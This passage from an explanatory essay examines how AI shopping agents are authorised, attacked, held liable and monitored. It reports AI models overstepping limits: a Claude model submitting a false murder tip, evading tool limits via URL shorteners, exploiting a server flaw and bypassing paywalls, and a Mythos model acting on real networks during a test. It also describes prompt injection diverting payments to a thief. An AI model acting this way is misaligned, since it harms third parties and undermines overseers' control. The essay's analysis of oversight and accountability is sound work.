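4. The agent signs a closed version of each mandate. Both contain a fingerprint of the shop's signed cart, so a later change to the goods or the price would show.
5. The company that holds the shopper's card details checks the Payment Mandate against the shopper's limits. If it passes, the company releases a payment credential to the agent.
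6. The agent gives the shop the payment credential and the Checkout Mandate. The shop checks the mandate against its own cart and the shopper's limits, and its payment processor confirms that the credential is for this purchase.
7. The shop and the payment processor return signed receipts, which the parties can produce together with the mandates in a dispute.

If the shopper is present, the shopper approves the final cart on the trusted screen, and no open mandate is necessary.

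The checks would catch the 20 per cent price increase that got past GPT-5.1, because ordinary code compares the total with the shopper's limit. They could also catch a subscription, if the mandate had a rule about repeat charges. They wouldn't catch a poor choice within the limits, such as buying from an unreliable seller the shopper never thought to exclude.

The signature may also be weaker evidence of consent than it seems. AP2 accepts mandates signed by a trusted agent provider in place of the user. The record would then rest partly on the provider's claim that the user agreed, and the provider would have a stake in any dispute over the agent's mistake. A user's own signature is better evidence, though it shows only what was on the screen, not whether the user read it.

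Visa and Mastercard have their own systems, which deal mainly with whether an agent may pay. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, has agents sign their requests so that merchants can recognize the agents Visa has approved. The requests can also carry information about the customer and the payment. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained* classes Visa's protocol with AP2 as a system for authorization. Mastercard's Agent Pay, introduced in April 2025, replaces the card number with a token that belongs to a registered agent and works within the limits the cardholder has set.

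### The shop that reads none of it

AP2 depends on the shop, which has to sign the cart, check the mandate and return a receipt. A shop that refuses agents will do none of this. Its checkout page has a button for placing an order but nowhere to present a mandate. South and colleagues' delegation token has the same weakness, because some of its limits work only if the service enforces them.

The agent would therefore enter such a shop the usual way, through the shopper's signed-in session. The shopper may have signed a mandate for one $60 cartridge, but the session still lets the agent do nearly everything the shopper can. It may be able to buy a $900 printer with the saved card, read ten years of orders or change the delivery address. A mandate that the shop never receives can't prevent this, but it can help to show afterwards that the agent exceeded its authority.

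Some limits work without the shop's help. A card issuer can decline a payment above $60, but only if the agent uses the limited card rather than the one saved in the account. The developer can run ordinary software between the model and the browser to block websites outside the task. That software is less reliable at limiting what the agent does on the shop's own site, where the buttons for a single purchase and a subscription may be on the same page and the shop can move them without warning. The shopper could also open a second account for the agent with one address, a prepaid card and no order history. This is clumsy, and some shops may not allow it, but it limits what the agent can reach even if a malicious page takes control of it.

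### People nobody asked

A separate account would also keep the agent away from the address of the shopper's sister, who has agreed to none of this.

Messages raise this problem far more often. Suppose the shopper can't remember which cartridge the printer takes and tells the agent to check their email. It searches for "toner" and opens a message in which a friend mentions a broken printer and then describes a divorce. The friend chose to tell the shopper about the divorce, but probably never imagined that the message would pass through an AI developer's servers.

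The law often doesn't require the friend's consent. US federal law lets an email provider release a stored message if either the sender or a recipient agrees. The EU's data protection law exempts purely personal activities, but not the companies that provide the means for them. The developer would therefore need a legal basis for handling the friend's data, but it doesn't have to be consent.

Asking every correspondent for consent would be impractical, since an old mailbox may hold messages from thousands of people. South and colleagues draw on contextual integrity, the idea that information should move only in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. Whether a use is appropriate depends on who receives the information, what it is and on what conditions they receive it. A friend might not mind software reading their email to find a printer model, much as a spam filter already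 reads it. But they could reasonably object if the developer kept the message, trained a model on it or let the agent use it in a different task.

South and colleagues suggest separate credentials for separate settings, so that an assistant can't use work documents to fill in personal forms. For email, a narrow credential could let the agent search only order confirmations from shops, so it couldn't open the friend's message. But the mail provider would have to offer such a credential. An agent that works through the ordinary inbox can open whatever its user can, including messages that other people sent in confidence.

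## Who answers for what the agent does?

A signed mandate can help show that an agent went beyond its instructions, but it doesn't determine who pays for the result. No general US statute assigns liability for computer-use agents, so courts have to apply rules written for employees, faulty machines, stolen bank cards and slander.

The toner order could go wrong in ways that fall under different rules. The agent might order ten cartridges instead of one, let a malicious page divert the payment to a thief, or post a false review in the shopper's name.

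### Why the software isn't an agent in law

In common law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. A secretary who orders toner for an employer is an agent. The employer has to honour orders that the secretary had actual or apparent authority to place. If the secretary carelessly injures someone while at work, the employer has to pay under the rule of vicarious liability, even if the employer did nothing wrong. The secretary also owes the employer loyalty and reasonable care.

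Software can't agree to anything, owes no duties and has no money. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law that judges often follow, therefore treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. The company that develops the software could be the shopper's legal agent, but only if it agreed to act for the shopper. Developers generally present themselves as selling a service instead.

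A court could still apply these rules by analogy and treat the shopper as the software's employer. That would be harsh, because an employer chooses and trains its staff and can spread the cost of their mistakes across a business, while a shopper can do little more than write a clear instruction.

### Ten cartridges instead of one

Suppose the agent orders ten cartridges at $55 each. The shopper has spent $550, of which $495 went on toner they didn't ask for.

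US statutes on electronic agents don't clearly release the shopper, because the shopper's own software made the mistake. The Model Law on Automated Contracting has a more helpful rule. The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted it in 2024 as a template for national legislation. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. But the other party can't rely on the action if both of these are true:

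1. The person who used the system could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew this, or could reasonably be expected to have known it.

An order for ten cartridges from a household that buys two a year might meet both conditions, but an order for two probably wouldn't. It is less clear what a shop "knows" when only its software has processed the order. The Model Law also has no legal force until a country enacts it.

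If an agent orders ten of an item instead of one, the shopper would usually return the other nine. EU law lets consumers withdraw from most online purchases within 14 days without giving a reason, though they often have to pay the return postage. US federal law has no general equivalent, so a US shopper depends mainly on the shop's returns policy. The shop would owe more if it had caused the error, for example by presetting the quantity to ten, because consumer protection law prohibits deceptive pages.

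The payment firm probably owes nothing. US law caps a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50, but the cap doesn't apply if the person using the card had actual, implied or apparent authority. In 1991 the Second Circuit held a company liable for about $89,000 of aviation fuel because it had entrusted its card to a pilot who then exceeded his instructions. Under the card network's rules, the card issuer can take a disputed payment back from the merchant's bank, but these chargebacks mostly cover fraud, missing goods and goods that don't match their description. A chargeback wouldn't help much here because the shop sent exactly what the agent ordered.

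The shopper could accuse the developer of negligence, which means harming someone to whom it owed a duty of care by failing to take reasonable care. Some US courts test reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a runaway barge. Reasonable care requires a precaution if its cost, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L.

Suppose the agent gets the quantity wrong once in 2,000 orders and each error costs $30 in postage and trouble. The expected loss, P × L, is 1.5 cents per order. Asking the shopper to confirm the quantity might take ten seconds, worth about 5.6 cents at $20 an hour, so the formula wouldn't require confirmation. But ordinary software could compare the basket with the instruction for almost nothing, and a developer that omitted this check would look careless.

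Even a careless developer might not have to pay for a user's financial losses. Many US courts apply the economic loss rule, which generally bars negligence claims for purely financial loss when the parties could have dealt with the risk by contract. Here the developer writes that contract and can use it to limit its own liability. OpenAI's terms, for example, have capped its liability to US consumers at the greater of $100 and what they paid for the service over the previous 12 months. For someone who paid $20 a month throughout that period, the cap would be $240.

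Developers could use their own advice against a careless user. Anthropic recommends that people write specific prompts and review its browser agent's proposed actions before approving them. Although this advice is not a contract term, it would support an argument that a user who ignored it was partly at fault.

### A payment to a thief

Now suppose hidden text on a page convinces the agent that the shop's checkout has moved. The agent pays a thief $900 and no toner arrives.

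If the money came from a US bank account, the main rule is Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978. It limits what consumers lose through an unauthorized transfer, which has three elements:

1. Someone other than the consumer initiated the transfer.
2. That person had no actual authority to do so.
3. The consumer received no benefit from it.

However, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorized if the consumer gave the person who made it the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer had already told the bank that the person could no longer make transfers. In the official commentary's example, a family member or co-worker exceeds the authority they received, and the consumer bears the whole loss.

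If the agent types a debit card number into a fake checkout page and a thief then charges the card, the shopper has a good claim. The thief initiated the charge, and the commentary treats a means of access obtained by fraud differently from one the consumer chose to share.

The shopper is in a worse position if the agent sent the money from a signed-in bank account, because the bank can argue that the shopper bears the loss no matter who made the transfer. If the agent is only a tool, the bank can argue that the shopper initiated the transfer, just as someone does when a caller tricks them into sending money. If the developer made the transfer, the bank can argue that the shopper gave the developer access.

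A better description is that the thief initiated the transfer by taking control of the agent, as if they had taken over the shopper's laptop. The law on this is unsettled, but Regulation E also requires the bank to prove that a transfer was authorized, and doesn't let it make consumers bear more of the loss because they were careless. A shopper who ignored Anthropic's advice to use a browser profile without access to banking would therefore keep this protection.

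| How the agent paid | What limits the shopper's loss | Where the claim may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card | $50 for unauthorized use, or a chargeback because the goods never arrived | The shopper misses the deadline for a dispute |
| Debit card | Regulation E: $50 if the shopper reports the theft within two business days of learning of it, and up to $500 after that. Later losses can be unlimited if the shopper doesn't report within 60 days of the statement | The bank treats the agent as someone with permission to use the card |
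| Transfer from the bank account | Regulation E, if the transfer was unauthorized | The bank argues that the shopper sent the money or gave the agent access |

A credit card is the safest choice because a claim for missing goods doesn't depend on who initiated the payment. The thief's bank may then bear the loss if the thief has emptied the account.

The shopper could sue the developer and argue that the attack was foreseeable, since developers publish their own figures on prompt injection. The economic loss rule and the developer's terms would again be obstacles. US product liability can make a manufacturer pay for a defect without proof of carelessness, but it mainly covers injury and damage to property other than the product itself. US courts also disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of Character.AI's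 chatbot app.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive resolves that question for Europe. Member states must apply it to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. It covers software, including cloud-based AI systems. An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a link between them, but not carelessness. Courts can order a developer to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if it refuses. They can also presume one if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. The developer can't exclude this liability in its terms, and a hacker's part in the damage doesn't reduce what it owes.

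Yet the directive would barely help the toner shopper. It compensates people for death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use for professional purposes. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the $900 falls outside it. Someone whose agent deleted their family photographs would have a stronger claim. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025, leaving most of those claims to national law.

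If the hidden text was in a seller's listing on the shop's marketplace, the shopper might also blame the shop. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act generally protects websites from liability for content that others supply. EU law protects them too, but a shop can lose that protection if it learns of an illegal listing and leaves it up.

### A false review

Suppose the right cartridge arrives and the shopper tells the agent to leave a review. The agent falsely writes that the seller deals in counterfeits, and the seller loses business.

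In the United States, a private business suing for defamation generally has to prove at least negligence. The shopper may have been negligent in letting software publish a review under their name without reading it. They have a better defence if they only asked for toner and the agent added the review without being asked. In both cases the platform can rely on Section 230 because it didn't write the accusation.

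The developer's liability is uncertain. Section 230 protects a company from liability for information that someone else provided, but here the developer's model wrote the sentence. In 2025, OpenAI won a defamation case in Georgia over a ChatGPT response to a journalist, which said that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzlement. The judge gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors and to the journalist's disbelief. A published review carries no such warning, and readers assume it describes a customer's own experience.

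The developer's terms can't limit what the developer owes the seller, who never agreed to them. The seller may therefore have a stronger claim against the developer than the shopper does. The payment firm has no part in this dispute, and the EU directive doesn't cover damage to reputation.

### How much blame goes with the tool?

The Ninth Circuit held that Comet's users, not Perplexity, access Amazon's computers. Perplexity had told the court that its assistant was "mere computer software" with no intent apart from what the user directs. If that were a general rule, the shopper would count as the person who ordered ten cartridges, paid the thief and accused the seller of fraud.

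Smith did not go that far, and left tort claims open. Anti-hacking law depends on who entered the computer, but someone who did not enter it can still be negligent if they could have prevented the harm with reasonable care. Similarly, a car manufacturer is responsible for faulty brakes even though someone else is driving.

Describing an agent as a tool can help a claim against its developer, because companies that make tools are subject to product liability. A developer that has told one court it only supplies software would find it awkward to tell another that it doesn't make a product. But the description also removes vicarious liability, which requires an employee or a legal agent, so the person suing has to show that someone was careless or that the product was defective. If a careful shopper uses a carefully built agent and it still makes a costly mistake, the person harmed may have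 no claim against anyone.

A company has trouble avoiding liability by blaming its own software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 after its website's chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. California went further with a law that took effect in January 2026, which bars people and companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that somebody else was more at fault.

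A fair division of responsibility would probably depend on what each party could see and control. A shopper who typed "ten" should pay for ten, and one who asked for a damaging review should answer for it. The developer can more easily prevent a misread quantity or a known attack. Approval screens complicate this division because a court may treat a click on "approve" as the shopper's decision, even though most people in Anthropic's experiment approved a plainly dangerous command. Developers therefore have an incentive to add approval screens that shift blame to users without protecting them much.

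### A false tip about a murder

In one case, an AI model submitted a false statement with no customer involved. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia's police collect tips. Claude filled in the form for a real unsolved killing, writing "I may have information regarding this case," according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

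The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They then found it in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

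Two days after telling the police, the company published Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which groups the cases it had found into four categories:

- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee.
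- It used URL-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it used to fetch webpages.

Fortune reported another case involving a form, in which Claude was supposed to stop before submitting information to a government website but submitted it anyway. Most of the behaviour followed a pattern Anthropic calls persistence, in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around the obstacle when it should stop. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reported that the disclosure prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

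Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact. The police account supports this for the false tip, since no detective saw it. Outsiders can't check most of the other cases, because Anthropic withheld the organizations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

### Identification, logs and notice

A signed request would have let the police website reject Claude's form or label it as automated, and the police would have known whom to call. But the tip went into a spam folder that apparently nobody was checking, so a name attached to it might have gone unread too. Crime-tip websites also have a good reason not to require identification, since some witnesses will only come forward anonymously.

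The incident probably couldn't have been discovered without logs, but keeping them wasn't enough. Anthropic's earlier search for more serious incidents shows how easily a company can miss something in its own records. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The company then found a fourth case, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. A wider search covered about 481 million transcripts, of which Claude reviewed 9.2 million. It found no other case as severe, but a false statement in a public web form wouldn't have counted as one.

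A short list of an agent's consequential actions on live websites would be easier to check than complete transcripts. The software could record each time the agent submitted a form, sent a message or paid for something, and alert a person if the task didn't call for that action. Someone could then have seen the Philadelphia tip the same day.

Prompt notice would have made little difference in Philadelphia because the spam filter had already caught the tip. If the filter had let it through, investigators could have spent up to 81 days on a false lead.

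None of these measures would have stopped Claude from sending the tip. Anthropic could have prevented that by using copies of websites or blocking submissions to real ones. After the summer's cybersecurity incidents, it had added a program that blocks models when they try to escape a test or unexpectedly obtain internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains. The program probably wouldn't have helped either, since Claude was meant to be on the web when it found the police form. In October, the company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

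### When no customer gave the instruction

It is easier to say who was responsible for the false tip than for most mistakes by a shopping agent, because Anthropic built the model, chose the task and ran it. If Claude is a tool, Anthropic was both its developer and its user.

Anthropic was not necessarily legally liable for the tip. Pennsylvania makes it a crime to knowingly give the police false information, but that would be hard to prove against a company whose staff apparently didn't know about the tip. A negligence claim requires damage, and the police lost almost no time. Anthropic therefore answered for the tip mostly by explaining itself and changing its practices. Police officials met its representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), and Anthropic said it was modifying Claude's training.

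Responsibility is more divided when an outside organization runs the test. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general releases. Someone who suffered a loss could argue that both organizations were careless.

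In the four cases from Anthropic's September report, an evaluation partner had built the tests, and a misconfiguration connected them to the open internet. A contract between a developer and a tester can settle how they share the cost of such a mistake, but it can't take away an outsider's right to sue either of them.

### Developer liability and insurance

Congress could hold developers liable without proof of carelessness. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from late 2026, would make them liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The other two major federal proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the MONITOR Act, focus on evaluating models and blocking dangerous ones. The AI LEAD Act of 2025, which like the other three is not law, would let people sue over defective AI products and restrict developers' use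 of contracts to avoid liability.

The SAFE AI Act's approach would suit the seller harmed by a false review, because the seller never chose to deal with an AI system. It might do less for the shopper, who chose to use the agent. The main objection is that developers can't control what people ask for. "Unintended" could also mean unintended by the developer or by the user. If a shopper asks for a furious review and gets one, the shopper intended it but the developer didn't. A broad rule could also lead developers to remove useful functions, or drive out the lone programmer who builds an agent for a relative.

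Legislators could limit liability to cases in which the agent departed from its user's instruction. For a shopper's own losses, they could follow the model of Regulation E and have the shopper bear a small fixed share and the developer bear the rest. The developer could then spread its losses over all its customers, as a bank does with fraud.

Mandatory insurance, like that for licensed payment companies in the EU, would ensure that a developer could pay damages. Insurers might also charge less for agents with good safeguards, which would reward careful developers before anyone was harmed.

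Agents are hard to insure because many can fail at once. Insurance works best when losses are mostly independent, as house fires usually are. If one malicious page misled 100,000 copies of the same agent into paying $900 each, the insurer would owe $90 million. Insurers also have few past claims to base prices on. They could limit their exposure by capping each policy, but the cap might leave victims unpaid after the kind of attack for which insurance would be most useful.

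### Records and reports

Activity records would help with all three toner failures, because the same loss could often be any party's fault. A useful record would include the shopper's instruction, the page as the agent saw it, the agent's action and any approval the shopper gave. For the ten cartridges, it could show whether the shopper typed "ten", the shop preset the quantity or the model entered the wrong number.

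A legal duty to keep records would also close a gap in the EU's new directive. A court can presume a defect when a developer refuses to disclose evidence it has, which gives developers some reason not to keep it. The EU's AI Act requires automatic logs for high-risk AI systems, but a shopping agent wouldn't normally count as high-risk.

Privacy is the main objection to records. A complete log of the toner task might contain the sister's address and the friend's email about a divorce, and it would be stored on the servers of the company the shopper would most likely face in a lawsuit. The duty to keep records could be limited to purchases, messages, posts and account changes. For a local agent, the log could stay on the shopper's device, with a cryptographic fingerprint stored elsewhere so that neither side could alter the log unnoticed.

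Incident reporting would let one person's bad experience protect others. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines these incidents mainly as severe events such as deaths and injuries, so it wouldn't cover the ten unwanted cartridges, and probably not the Philadelphia tip.

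A lower threshold would bring in many more trivial reports. It would also burden the developers that look hardest for problems, while a company that never searched its records would appear perfectly safe. Anthropic published its October report as part of an effort to be more open, and the report led to headlines about a false murder tip.

A simpler duty would be to tell the people affected. If a developer learned that its agent had sent someone a false statement or acted on their website without permission, it would have to notify them within a few days, however small the damage. The developer would also have to search regularly for such incidents, because otherwise it might never discover them and the deadline would never start.
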